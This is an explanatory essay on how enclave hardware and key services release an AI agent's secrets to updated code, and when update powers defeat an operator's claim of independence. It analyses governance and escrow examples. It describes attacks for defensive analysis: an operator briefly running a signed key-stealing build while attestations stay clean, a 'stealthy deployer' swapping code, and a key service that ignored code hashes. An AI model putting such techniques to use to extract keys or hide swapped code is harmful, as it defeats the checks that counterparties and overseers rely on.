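# Whether code updates are compatible with an AI agent's independence from its operator

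## How an enclave holds an agent's secrets and passes them to new code

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts by itself, for example by posting to social media, signing payments or calling other software. Its operator, the person or organisation that built or deployed it, normally holds every password and key it uses and can change its instructions at any time. Some developers have tried to give up that control in a way that outsiders can check. They run the agent inside protected hardware, keep its keys there, and publish evidence of which program is running. An early example is TEE_HEE, an agent from October 2024 with its own account on the social network X and wallet for the cryptocurrency ether. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* presents it as a way for researchers to show that no human is steering an agent after setup.

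Such projects claim operator independence, meaning that the operator cannot direct the agent, take its keys or replace its behaviour during a stated period. Software updates make this claim harder to uphold. Developers want to be able to change the code because programs have bugs and models become outdated, but a new version that takes over the agent's wallet could be written to empty it. Much therefore depends on how the agent's secrets pass from one version of the code to the next.

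### Enclaves, measurements and attestations

The administrator of an ordinary server can read the memory of every program on it, including any private keys stored there. An enclave, a type of trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes two families of this hardware. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate a single process, while Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, so existing software can run inside with little change. Both families block access even by the host's operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. This isolation has failed before, and *Dstack* cites side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from indirect traces of a computation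 such as its timing, as a reason not to rely on one chip to secure a whole system.

The hardware also has to identify the program it protects, which it does with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the exact code and settings loaded into the enclave. A hash function turns input of any length into a short value of fixed length, and changing one character of the input gives an unrelated value. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes how SGX computes the measurement. While the enclave loads, the processor logs each memory page's contents, relative position and security flags. When loading ends, the processor stores the final SHA-256 hash of that log in a register called MRENCLAVE, which ordinary software can't write to. A TDX machine boots a whole operating system, so it is measured in stages. Each component hashes the next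 one before starting it and records the result in a hardware register.

An attestation is a hardware-signed statement that an enclave with a given measurement is running. In SGX, remote attestation works roughly as follows. A verifier outside the machine sends a challenge containing a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The enclave creates a new key pair, hashes the public key together with its response, and gives the hash to the processor, which returns a report containing the enclave's measurement and that hash. A special enclave on the same machine, the Quoting Enclave, verifies the report and signs it with a key that no other software on the machine can access. The verifier then checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and uses the public key to open an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.

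The signed report must include the public key. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) explains that an attacker could otherwise attach a genuine attestation to a different key pair and pass off that pair's public key as the enclave's.

A measurement is only a hash, so somebody still has to link it to source code that people have read. Developers can do this with reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the published source gets an identical file and therefore an identical hash. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough of the dstack framework, describes an alternative for programs too complex to build reproducibly. The developer runs the build inside an enclave, from one named version of the source, and the hardware attests to the result. With either method, reviewers still have to judge whether the code is any good.

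### Why the agent's keys start inside

If an agent claims independence from its operator, its enclave has to create the agent's secrets itself. A private key that a person generated on a laptop and then copied into the enclave is little evidence of independence, because the person may have kept a copy. Intel originally designed SGx for secrets that an outside party already knows. In the lifecycle that Anati and colleagues describe, SGX software ships without sensitive data, and a service provider sends its secrets in after checking the enclave's attestation.

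A program can easily create a blockchain wallet without outside help, because the wallet's private key is essentially a large random number and its public address is calculated from that number. *TEE-enabled Social Games* describes an experiment in which a program generated an Ethereum private key inside an SGX enclave and stored it as an encrypted file. The developers then authorised the matching public key to issue tokens from a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain.

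Accounts on ordinary websites are harder to hand over to an enclave, since a human usually opens them and knows the first password. Marlin's *X Account encumbrance with Twitter Agent Service* describes a way to do this for X. Software in the enclave logs in to the agent's account and replaces the password with one it computes from key material held in the enclave. It revokes the old API keys and access tokens (the credentials programs use to access the account), creates new ones and stores them in the enclave. The email account also gets a machine-generated password, which matters because anyone who can read the email could probably reset the X password.

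### What an attestation leaves open

An attestation shows that a particular program was running and held a particular key at the time of the challenge, but not which other programs could obtain the same key later.

That gap exists because everything in an enclave's protected memory disappears when its process ends. To survive a restart, an agent must keep an encrypted copy of its secrets outside the enclave. Some mechanism then has to give the decryption key to the restarted program, and it needs a release rule, which determines which code may receive the agent's secrets.

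An observer who wants assurance about the future has to examine the release rule as well as the measurement. If the rule admits only the program now running, today's attestation is also good evidence about next month. But if it admits anything the operator has signed, an observer who verifies a harmless program today learns almost nothing about the program that may hold the wallet next week. Zhou and colleagues concede that the hardware protects the integrity of code during execution but cannot by itself stop an administrator from deploying malicious code.

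### Keys tied to one exact image

Intel calls the encryption of enclave data for outside storage sealing. An SGX enclave obtains its sealing key through a processor instruction named EGETKEY. The processor does not keep a stock of such keys. It derives each one on request from a secret set into the chip during manufacture, which according to Intel (2016) the company itself does not know, and from properties of the enclave that makes the request. In the strictest policy, the property that counts is the measurement:

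sealing key = f(chip secret, MRENCLAVE)

Under this rule, version 1 of an agent generates a wallet key on its first start, requests the sealing key, encrypts the wallet key with it and writes the result to disk. After a restart, the same image produces the same MRENCLAVE, so the processor derives the same sealing key and the agent can decrypt the file. If the developer then loads version 2, which differs only by a one-line repair, the MRENCLAVE changes, the processor derives a different sealing key, and decryption fails. This happens regardless of who wrote version 2 or why. The sealing key also depends on the chip secret, so a second computer cannot decrypt the file even if it runs the identical application, according to Intel's *Video Series*. The agent's state is therefore lost if the machine fails.

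Anati and colleagues recommend this policy when old data should no longer be used after someone finds a vulnerability. In their example, the service provider cancels a login credential and issues a new one to the repaired enclave. No issuer can cancel and replace an agent's wallet key, so any money at the address stays under the control of the flawed code.

The rule also governs only what the processor does. Version 1 could contain a routine that sends the wallet key to another enclave over an encrypted channel, and the hardware would not prevent it. Sealing to an exact image keeps secrets within that image only if its code has no such routine, which reviewers can confirm only by reading the source.

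### Keys tied to whoever signed the image

SGX offers a second policy, made for software that changes. Before distribution, the developer signs a certificate containing the enclave's expected MRENCLAVE and the developer's public key. When the enclave loads, the processor checks the signature and compares the MRENCLAVE it has just computed with the one in the certificate. If both checks pass, it stores a hash of the developer's public key in another register, MRSIGNER. All enclaves from the same signer have the same MRSIGNER value, and sealing can use that value in place of the exact measurement:

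sealing key = f(chip secret, MRSIGNER, security version number)

The security version number (SVN) keeps old, vulnerable releases from reading newer data. An enclave may request the sealing key only for its own SVN or a lower one. Suppose version 1 (SVN 1) has a security hole that version 2 (SVN 2) fixes. When version 2 first starts, it requests the SVN 1 key, opens the old file, and reseals the contents under the SVN 2 key. If somebody later reloads version 1, the processor will not derive the SVN 2 key for it, so version 1 cannot read anything version 2 has sealed under that key. The SVN is separate from the product's version number, so a signer can publish several releases with the same SVN and raise it only when older releases should lose access to newer data.

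The SVN protects data sealed after the update, but an agent's wallet key dates from before it. Whoever runs the machine can keep a backup of the original file, and version 1 can still open that backup with the SVN 1 key. Only moving the money to a new wallet would protect it from this.

The more serious limit is that the SVN blocks only old code. The processor checks who signed a build but not what the build does, so any new build with the same signer and an equal or higher SVN can open all the stored data. An operator who holds the signing key could write a version that prints the wallet key to the screen, sign it, run it for a minute with the machine offline, and then reload the original version. Every attestation an outsider requested before or after that minute would show the original measurement.

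An outsider also cannot tell from the attestation which sealing policy an enclave uses, because SGX attestations contain both MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER, whichever of the two the program uses for sealing. The program's code sets the policy, and it is worth reading because the simplified sealing function in Intel's developer kit uses the signer's identity by default. A developer who uses that function may have adopted the signer rule without considering the alternative.

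### Keys tied to an approved-code list

Both SGX policies tie the secrets to one chip. In *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, Zhou and Yin assume that such chips can be compromised and propose moving the keys into software. A separate key service, itself running in enclaves, generates the secrets and gives them to application enclaves after checking their attestations. An application can then keep access to its data when it moves to new hardware, and an upgraded version can open the old data under controlled conditions.

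The proposal became part of dstack, an open-source framework that runs ordinary software containers (packaged programs with everything they need) inside TDX virtual machines. AI services including OpenRouter and NEAR AI use it, according to dstack's own overview. The framework also has a local mode, which Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* recommends for testing and single machines; there each virtual machine generates its own keys and cannot share them. In production a key service does the work. It holds one root key and derives every application's keys from it:

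application key = KDF(root key, application ID, purpose)

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way calculation that always gives the same output for the same inputs. Whether an application keeps its keys after an update therefore depends on the inputs. Zhou and Yin's draft included a hash of the application's code, so an update would have changed the keys, and described updates as a special kind of key rotation. Today's dstack uses the application ID, which stays constant across updates. Phala's *Create crypto wallet* shows developers how to derive a wallet this way, with the same identifier always giving the same key. On EigenCompute, a competing platform, an upgraded application also receives the same mnemonic, the list of words from which its wallets are derived, according to EigenCloud's *EigenCompute KMS overview*.

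In SGX sealing, the key is derived partly from the code's hash (its "measurement"), so a program with the wrong hash gets the wrong key. In dstack, the key service could compute the key for anyone, so protection depends on the service's own software checking the hash before it releases the key.

This makes the key service a target. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to run it. The simpler way is to give every node a full copy of the root key, so the service survives as long as one node does, but a break-in at any node exposes everything. The other way is to use Shamir's secret sharing to split the root key into shares, so that any *t* shares can reconstruct it but *t* − 1 reveal nothing about it. EigenCompute planned a distributed service of this kind, but during its alpha phase EigenLabs ran a single node for all applications.

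The approved-code list, which contains the acceptable hashes, is stored in a smart contract. Zhou and Yin chose a blockchain because of an attack they call the stealthy deployer. A deployer publishes a harmless program and people entrust it with private data. The deployer then quietly installs a version that copies the data out, and afterwards reinstalls the harmless one. If the developer and the key service settle updates privately, nobody else has a record of the attack. Zhou and Yin think that requiring more people to approve an update would not make it visible either. Their principle is therefore that every change to the set of programs that may receive keys must begin on the blockchain, where anyone can observe it. This only makes these changes observable, and Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* lists as a remaining risk that an attacker registers new measurements and nobody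 notices.

### One dstack update, from changed file to released keys

Phala, the company that hosts dstack applications commercially, operates a shared contract called KmsAuth, which records the identity of the key service and the approved versions of the dstack operating system. Each application also has its own contract, DstackApp, which stores the approved code hashes, the approved machines, and the address of an owner who can change both lists. The owner can be one person's wallet or another contract that requires several signatures or a vote.

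The code hash, or compose hash, is the SHA-256 hash of a file named app-compose.json. This file contains the full text of the compose file, where the developer specifies the containers to run. It also contains any startup script, the names of the environment variables (settings supplied from outside) that the program may read, and switches such as whether the logs are public. Software sorts the entries into a standard order before hashing, so everyone who hashes the same file gets the same value. Even an extra space in the compose file changes the hash. However, zkSecurity found that the image behind a movable label such as "latest" could change while the compose hash stayed the same. Phala's conclusion that nobody can replace a container image without changing the compose hash therefore holds only if the compose file identifies the image by the image's own hash. The compose hash also doesn't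 cover the values of environment variables.

Suppose now that a developer wants the agent to run a newer container. Phala's *Updating with Onchain KMS* gives the sequence for an application whose owner is a single wallet:

1. The developer edits the compose file and submits it. Phala's server computes the new compose hash and replies that the hash needs an entry in the contract. The calculation uses no secret, so the developer can repeat it independently.
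2. The owner signs a transaction that calls the contract's addComposeHash function with the new value. The contract adds the hash to its list and publishes an event to that effect. If the virtual machine has moved to hardware it has not used before, the owner also has to approve the device.
3. Phala's server checks the transaction, reads the contract again, and restarts the virtual machine with the new file.
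4. As the machine boots, the firmware, kernel and file system go into the measurement registers one after another. The operating system then adds the application ID and the compose hash. It does this before requesting any keys, as zkSecurity confirmed, so the application cannot obtain its secrets first and identify itself later.
5. The virtual machine connects to the key service, and each side verifies the other's attestation. The key service checks the signature chain back to Intel and looks up the compose hash and the device in the DstackApp contract.
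6. If the contract lists both, the key service derives the application's keys and sends them over the encrypted connection. They include a key for the disk, a key for the encrypted environment variables and a signing key. The machine unlocks its disk and starts the new containers.

Approving code and running it are separate events. Phala's *Multisig and Governance* describes a variant for group-owned contracts in which days may pass between proposal and restart, while the agent keeps running under its old hash. The owner cannot create or rotate keys directly and can only choose which code is eligible to receive them, but that may well be enough for an owner who wants to obtain the keys.

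An unlisted image can still boot, and the hardware will issue a valid attestation containing its hash. But the key service finds no matching entry and withholds the keys, so the program can neither read the agent's disk nor sign with its wallet. On Phala's hosted platform, the attempt would normally fail earlier, because the server checks the contract before restarting the machine and returns an error if the hash is not listed there. The key service's own check is the one that protects against an intruder who takes over Phala's servers and pushes altered code onto the machine, because the intruder would still lack the owner's signature.

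All this depends on the key service performing the check. zkSecurity tested the demonstration setup in dstack's public instructions and found that its key service ignored the compose hash and returned the original keys to any version. A malicious host could have added a startup script, which runs with full privileges, and used it to read the agent's long-term secrets, even though the measurement correctly recorded the altered script. The developers responded by extending the documentation. Anyone judging a deployed agent therefore needs to verify the key service's code and configuration as well as the agent's attestation.

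Old versions remain eligible to receive keys after an update. The contract keeps the earlier hash on its list until the owner calls removeComposeHash, and because the keys depend only on the application ID, a reloaded old version can read whatever the newer one wrote. SGX's security version number blocks this automatically, but in dstack the owner must remember to remove the old hash. Removal affects only later key requests, so a program that is already running still has the keys it received at boot.

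The three release rules therefore differ in what a new version of an agent inherits. In the table, "public identity" means whatever outsiders use to recognise the agent, such as its wallet address.

| Release rule | Keys | Stored data | Public identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact image (sealing to MRENCLAVE) | Stay with the old build | Unreadable to any new build | New measurement and new wallet address |
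| Same signer (sealing to MRSIGNER) | Pass to any build from that signer with an equal or higher SVN, on the same machine | Readable to those builds; closed to older builds once resealed under a higher SVN | Same wallet address and signer, new measurement |
| Approved-code list (dstack) | The same keys go to every listed build | Readable to every listed build, including old ones still on the list | Same application ID, contract address and wallet address, new compose hash |

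## What operator independence means and how an update path can defeat it

Signer-based sealing and approved-code lists both let someone pass an agent's wallet to new code. Whether that breaks a promise of independence depends on who holds this power and what the operator promised.

### The claim and its period

An agent is independent of its operator only if the operator cannot direct it, take its keys or replace its behaviour at any time during the stated period. An operator who copied the keys could sign payments without changing how the agent behaves, and one who could send it binding instructions would need neither the keys nor new code. The operator must be unable to do these things, because a promise not to do them may be impossible to verify. As Nous Research points out, developers can promise to forget an agent's password, but nobody can check whether they have.

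The period of independence needs a beginning and an end. In the TEE_HEE experiment, the attestation marked the beginning. The enclave produced it immediately after resetting the X account's password, and the signed data included the account's name. Seven days after launch, the program was due to print the credentials to its debug log so that a human administrator could recover the account. This planned return of control is consistent with the claim of independence because it falls outside the period. However, anyone who started dealing with the agent on day five could rely on its independence for only two more days.

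### What the claim leaves out

Autonomy is the property that developers most often advertise. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) defines it as the degree to which an agent operates without continuous human direction. An agent can be highly autonomous in this sense without being independent of its operator. Truth Terminal, an AI persona on X, produced its own text, but according to Nous Research its creator also held the account and the private key, and could have posted in its name. NEAR's *Shade Agents* presents the blockchain project's agents as the first truly autonomous ones, but also explains that a DAO (an organisation that decides by its members' votes) can manage the approved code hash and so update their models. Certifying an agent's autonomy would not show who can change it either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates that state the maximum level of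 autonomy at which an agent acts. Each certificate covers one technical specification and one operating environment, and the developer has to renew it after a change to either.

Immutability means that the code cannot change. A frozen program may still contain a command that lets its operator control it, in which case it is not independent. Decentralisation concerns how many separate parties run a system or enforce its rules. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* stresses that thousands of blockchain nodes enforce the approved-code list. But if one person's wallet owns the contract, those nodes will enforce that person's decisions.

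Harnik, Ta-Shma and Tsfadia (2018), in *It Takes Two to #MeToo*, set a higher standard than operator independence. They designed a group of enclaves that stores sexual harassment complaints and discloses them to the authorities only when a second complaint names the same perpetrator. They call such a program autonomous if no external party can influence or inspect it. By that standard, an agent is not autonomous if token holders can vote to change its code, though it may still be independent of its operator.

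Their design also shows that the power to stop an agent differs from the power to steer it. Each enclave works only while it has current leases, which are signed permissions with an expiry date, from a set number of administrators. The administrators can halt the enclaves by not renewing the leases, but even all of them together cannot extract the encryption key. The makers of TEE_HEE could likewise switch off the one machine it ran on. Hu and Rong reserve the word "sovereignty" for agents that no single party can terminate, and operator independence does not require that. The distinction between stopping and steering blurs when inaction has a known result, because an operator who can halt an agent just before a deadline can bring about whatever follows from missing it.

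### From update power to control

The case against updatable agents is a short argument:

1. An agent's secrets go to whatever code the release rule accepts.
2. Whoever can change what the rule accepts can install code that obeys them.
3. So the agent is only as independent as that power is out of the operator's reach.

Harnik and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion about their own system, writing that an ability to upgrade undermines the "entire security premise". The system's enclaves give the encryption key only to enclaves running exactly the same code. They nevertheless expected to need bug fixes, even for a program as simple as theirs. They propose writing an override into the first version that lets an enclave with a different measurement receive the key if it presents enough special leases. These leases should require consent from people beyond the regular administrators, such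 as high-ranking managers.

The first premise describes dstack accurately, provided the key service checks the code hash. It needs broader wording for designs in which the agent never receives the valuable key. In NEAR's *Agent Contract*, an approved agent calls a function in a blockchain contract, which then requests a signature from a separate multi-party signing service. New code gains the authority to request signatures, which is about as useful as the key to anyone who wants to move the money. The rule can also cover hardware. According to NEAR's *Shade Agent Framework 2.0* (2026), the contract has, since version 2.0, required the owner to approve both a set of measurements and the physical processors on which the agent may run.

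The second premise is true of a plain approved-code list, which accepts any code whose hash is on it, whether that code is an honest repair or a routine for emptying the wallet. Lit Protocol runs its service in dstack enclaves, and its *Upgrade Governance* presents the separation of approval from deployment as a safeguard. That separation protects against the operator only if someone else controls one of the steps. The premise fails more clearly when the approver has to wait until the promised period is over, or when the new code is bound by limits that no approval can remove.

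The conclusion in step 3 is therefore conditional, and it does not show that every update path defeats independence. Harnik and colleagues are right that an update path fails their own standard, because they wanted no human to be able to obtain the key and an update path lets someone obtain it. Operator independence requires excluding only the operator. Their override illustrates the difference, since requiring managers to approve an upgrade better protects the data from rogue administrators, but not from the organisation that employs both groups.

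### Three questions about any update path

To find out whether a particular update path defeats the claim, one can ask:

1. Who can approve a change without outside consent?
2. How long must they wait before it applies?
3. What can no change ever alter?

The answers can be stated formally. Call a group of key holders a sufficient coalition if its members can get a change approved with nobody else's consent, and let *S* be the set of all sufficient coalitions. Let *O* be the set of key holders whom the operator controls, including the operator. *D* is the delay between approval and application, and *h* is the length of the promised period. *P* is the set of outcomes that the operator promised to be unable to cause, and *L*, the fixed limits, is the set of outcomes that no update can bring about. The operator can use the update path to break the promise if

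some coalition *C* in *S* lies entirely within *O*, and *D* < *h*, and *P* is not contained in *L*.

An update path defeats the claim of independence only if all three conditions hold. The claim therefore survives if every sufficient coalition includes an outsider, if the delay lasts at least as long as the promise, or if the fixed limits cover everything promised.

Working out *S* and *O* requires care. Lit Protocol states that no employee and no single party can push code alone, because two of the four signers of a multisignature wallet must approve each new hash. But it also says that Lit controls the wallet. If "the operator" means one employee, every sufficient coalition includes somebody else. If it means the company, and the company directs its signers, a sufficient coalition lies within *O*, with no timelock to delay its updates.

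*S* must also include every route by which different code can obtain the keys. At Lit, reverting to an older approved version takes no signatures, so whoever can restart the machine is a sufficient coalition for doing so. A counterparty should therefore read every build on the approved list at the start of the period, not only the one running. A separate wallet, which requires agreement from two of three signers at Phala, controls the list of permitted operating-system images and key-service instances, so the counterparty should consider those signers too. *S* can also be empty. Phala's *Multisig Governance* warns that an owner who transfers the contract to an address that cannot sign can never update the application again.

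If *S* included every group that could conceivably intervene, no agent would be independent of anyone, since most of a blockchain's validators could in theory agree to rewrite the contract. Political philosophers have had the same problem defining when a group has power over a person. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, suggest a workable limit. On their account, a group can frustrate someone's choice only if its members would act together once each of them wanted the result enough. Strangers usually would not act together, because each expects the others to do nothing, but the signers of a multisignature wallet would, since the wallet exists to collect their signatures.

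The delay *D* is the delay on the fastest route open to the operator. In the simplest arrangement in Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts*, a single account is the administrator and its actions execute immediately, so *D* = 0. A timelock raises *D* only if the operator cannot shorten or remove it without waiting just as long. The comparison with *h* also assumes that no change is pending when the period begins. Under a 14-day timelock, a change approved nine days before the period begins takes effect five days into it. If the operator promises independence forever, no finite delay is enough, and a delay can at most give users notice. NEAR's *Production Components*, for example, suggests a grace period during which users who dislike the incoming code can withdraw their funds.

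Fixed limits must be placed where an update cannot change them. NEAR strongly recommends building the agent's actions into the blockchain contract instead of the agent, because restrictions there still apply if someone breaks into the enclave. The same restrictions would bind a hostile update, as long as the operator cannot replace the contract or edit the restrictions. Limits rarely guarantee full operator independence, which also requires that the operator cannot replace the agent's behaviour. They usually support a narrower promise, such as that the operator cannot take the money.

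### An escrow for ten days

Suppose a buyer commissions software and deposits 30 ether with an agent. The agent must run agreed tests on the delivered program and pay the seller if it passes. If no working program has arrived by the end of day 10, the agent returns the money to the buyer. The operator promises to be unable to take the money or influence the decision during those 10 days, so *h* = 10 days.

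Three keys control the agent's approved-code list, and any two can add a build, with no delay and no fixed limits. The operator holds keys 1 and 2, and an auditor holds key 3. The operator can therefore approve a build alone. On day 0 the buyer verifies a genuine attestation of an honest program. On day 4 the operator signs with both keys to approve a build that sends the 30 ether to the operator's own wallet, restarts the agent with that build, and has the money within minutes. The auditor did nothing wrong and could not have prevented the transfer.

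The table changes one condition at a time and holds the others fixed. It covers only what the operator can do by updating the agent.

| Change to the starting case | Can the operator take the money during the ten days? | Can the operator choose who gets paid? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, at once | Yes, at once |
| An outsider takes over key 2 | Only if another key holder agrees | Only if another key holder agrees |
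| 7-day delay | Yes, from day 7 | Yes, from day 7 |
| 14-day delay, nothing pending on day 0 | No | No |
| A permanent contract holds the money and can pay only the buyer or the seller | No | Yes, at once |
| The same contract also checks the test results | No | No |

When the operator has one key, the result depends on the other two holders. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes a similar case, in which a slave has three masters and any two of them together can interfere with the slave. One master is willing to interfere and the other two refuse. Simpson argues that the slave is under the power of each master who refuses, because interference would follow if either changed their mind. The willing master has no such power, because he still needs a partner. In the escrow, if an auditor is ready to sign a dishonest build, the operator's choice alone decides whether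 the build gets a second signature, so that auditor's key belongs in *O* for the test.

Simpson also discusses a test by the philosopher Niko Kolodny that gives the same result. The test supposes that a single party wants to interfere, holds everyone else's will fixed as far as possible, and asks whether the interference happens. If both outside holders would refuse, the operator lacks power by this test, and the agent is independent of the operator. The agent is not independent of the outsiders, who can install any build they like if they agree with each other. Simpson thinks that a slave with three benevolent masters is still unfree, because two of them could always stop being benevolent. By Ingham and Lovett's criterion, too, the two outside key holders have real power over the escrow. The buyer therefore still depends on others, but on pairs of signers instead of the operator, which may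 well be an improvement.

With a 7-day delay, the buyer would see the hostile update coming but might be unable to withdraw in time. An escrow works because neither side can pull its money out alone, so a buyer warned on day 0 cannot leave by day 7 unless the seller agrees or the agent's code provides for such an emergency. The 14-day delay avoids this problem because the money leaves the agent before any new code can run, but it also prevents the operator from repairing a fault in the agent during the escrow.

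A fixed limit that lets a contract pay only the buyer or the seller makes theft impossible, even if the operator obtains every key the agent has. But the operator could still install a build that always finds in the seller's favour, perhaps for a share of the money. To prevent this, the contract itself has to verify the test results, which leaves the agent with little to decide. This is possible for software tests with a definite outcome. It would be much harder if the seller had delivered an essay and the agent had to judge its quality, which is presumably the kind of work people would want an AI agent to do.

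### Whether an unused power does any harm

An operator may object that none of this matters as long as nobody uses the two keys, because the buyer and seller still get exactly the service they were promised and an unused power does them no harm.

Political philosophers have long argued about a similar objection. One view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* traces to Hobbes, Bentham and Mill among others, holds that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. A slave whose kind master does not interfere then has considerable freedom. Philosophical republicans find this absurd. They define freedom as having no master who could interfere at will, whether or not the master does. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, reports that in contemporary versions of this view any degree of such domination reduces a person's freedom somewhat.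 Critics reply that this is only a more obscure way of describing security from interference. Republicans answer that a very benevolent master may provide that security and is still a master.

Not all of this carries over to software. One can accept the argument about slaves and still deny that an escrow agent has any freedom to lose. The buyer and the seller are the ones with something at stake, and they may reasonably care only about how likely the operator is to interfere. If the operator is a well-known company that would be prosecuted for theft, the risk may be small enough to ignore. Ingham and Lovett allow for such cases by treating a possible motive as ignorable if nobody would act differently once it became common knowledge that the person lacks it. In their example, a person could lock a housemate indoors but would go to prison for it, and normally nobody has reason to take that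 power into account.

The objection is weaker where the operator is anonymous or the sum is large. Ingham and Lovett describe a husband whom the law allows to forbid his wife to take a job. She may be certain that he never would, but employers are less sure and do not try to recruit her. Because she expects this, she has less reason to learn the skills they want. His power changes her life even though he never interferes, and it would do so even if the employers trusted him, as long as she did not know that they did. The escrow can fail in the same way. A seller who is unsure about the operator will not start work, and a buyer who foresees this will not deposit the money, even if the buyer trusts the operator. Verifiable independence helps here because it gives both sides the same assurance and lets each see that the other has it.

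A power to interfere can also be harmless because the people exposed to it control its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Pettit's example in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her the keys, but only on terms she set. An escrow could copy this by requiring both buyer and seller to consent to any update during the ten days. The operator could then keep both keys, since no sufficient coalition would lie within *O*.

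At least one organisation has treated an unused upgrade power as a defect. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) sells readable names for blockchain addresses, and its token holders govern it through a DAO. nick.eth, in *[EP 5.27] [Executable] Revoke the DAO's ability to upgrade the name wrapper*, warned that a malicious DAO could use one contract's upgrade mechanism to seize names without their owners' consent. The proposal mentions no actual seizure, and the DAO voted to revoke the mechanism. The vote is limited evidence of what groups will give up, because a planned migration had already made the mechanism obsolete and the DAO kept its separate power to change the names' metadata.

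The buyer in the escrow also has to establish what powers the operator has. Anyone can read a contract's signature threshold, its delay and any pending changes on the blockchain, and can inspect the code of a contract that holds the money. The blockchain also lists the three addresses that may approve new builds, but it does not show who controls them. An operator who claims to have given key 2 to an outsider may have kept a copy, so the buyer has to rely on the operator's promise. A claim of independence is therefore easier to verify when it rests on a long delay or fixed limits than when it rests on who holds the keys.

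## Images that can never be changed

The most direct way to stop an operator from misusing updates is to build an agent that cannot receive any. An immutable image is an agent build whose secrets can never pass to any other build. Nobody can approve new code for such an agent, so the set *S* of sufficient coalitions is empty and the operator's promise can in principle last forever.

### How developers build one

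Designs differ mainly in what happens to the keys when the machine restarts. In the simplest design, the enclave creates its keys in protected memory and never writes them anywhere else. Later builds cannot get the keys because no copy remains after the process ends. But a power cut ends the agent and leaves the money in its wallet inaccessible, so this design suits an agent meant to run for a week better than one meant to run for years.

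An SGX program can survive restarts by sealing its keys to its exact measurement. TDX, which dstack uses, has no equivalent. *Loose SEAL* shows how to restore this feature by running an SGX enclave alongside the TDX machine. This workaround has a limited future because Intel is retiring SGX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the upcoming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to include it, though Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

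A third design relies on a key service. The owner of a dstack application can list a single code hash and then give the contract to an address that cannot sign, but this freezes only the application's own list. The separate signers who control Phala's operating-system images and key-service instances could presumably still admit a key service that ignores the list. The agent would be immutable only if those signers also gave up their powers, and they have other customers who want updates.

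An agent may also consist of several enclaves, for example one that runs the language model and one that holds the wallet. The wallet enclave should accept instructions only from the right model enclave, and the model enclave should send them only to the right wallet enclave. Writing each program's measurement into the other does not work, because adding the second program's measurement to the first changes the first program's own measurement, which makes the value already written into the second wrong.

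Chen and Zhang (2020), in *MAGE*, found a way around this. SHA-256 works through its input in order and keeps an intermediate value as it goes, so anyone who has that value and the rest of the input can finish the calculation. In MAGE, each enclave loads its own content *C* first and a shared segment *A* last. The segment lists the intermediate values of all *N* enclaves:

A = h(C₁), h(C₂), …, h(C_N)

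measurement of enclave i = the hash continued from h(C_i) over A

Every enclave carries the same *A*, so the wallet enclave can read the model enclave's intermediate value from its own memory, continue the hash over *A*, and obtain the model enclave's measurement. This avoids the circularity because the intermediate values do not depend on *A*. In the prototype, a 4-kilobyte memory page had room for the values of 85 enclaves, and deriving one measurement took about 22 microseconds on a laptop. The method also fixes the group as a whole, since changing any member changes *A* and therefore every other member's measurement.

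### What a counterparty has to check

A matching measurement tells a counterparty which program is running. To know that no later build can inherit the keys, the counterparty, or an auditor they trust, has to establish some further facts:

- The enclave created the keys itself, and its code either keeps them in memory or seals them to the exact measurement, not to the signer.
- The code has no routine that reveals the keys or sends them to a different program. If it copies them to a backup machine, it first confirms that the program there has the same measurement as its own.
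- The program does not download further code, settings or a model after it starts, because the measurement covers only what the enclave held at launch.
- The attestation reports that debug mode is off. In debug mode, the host can read a TDX machine's memory.
- If a key service holds the keys, its list contains only this build, and nobody can extend the list, replace the contract or change the key service's own code.
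- The machine has current firmware, and the operator cannot physically get at it.

The counterparty needs to make most of these checks only once, since the answers cannot change. It needs to repeat the last one for as long as it has anything at stake.

The counterparty must also be sure they are communicating with the machine they verified. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert such connections so that the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Such an attack could expose confidential documents sent to the agent. It matters less to someone who only sends money to a blockchain address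 contained in the signed attestation, because the payment goes to that address whichever machine is at the other end.

### The case for refusing updates

Chen and Zhang deliberately left out support for updates. New code changes an enclave's measurement and also affects whether its behaviour deserves trust, especially when users do not trust the developer. Chen and Zhang conclude that somebody should inspect each new version before relying on it. They also consider it risky to trust everything a developer signs, because an attacker who breaks into one of the developer's outdated enclaves may be able to use it against the others.

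This is a good argument against letting a new version inherit trust automatically, but not against new versions themselves. The developers of a MAGE group can still change one member, rebuild the others to match, and redeploy the whole group. Chen and Zhang object only to skipping the inspection, which happens when an update gives new code control of an existing wallet before the people with money in it have looked at the code. An immutable image prevents this for everyone, including people who would never have inspected the code.

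Chen and Zhang compare enclave applications to smart contract applications, which are also difficult to patch once deployed, and suggest that solutions for one might work for the other. The comparison helps explain the design's appeal. If nobody can alter a contract, its users need to read the code only once and do not have to follow its developer's later decisions.

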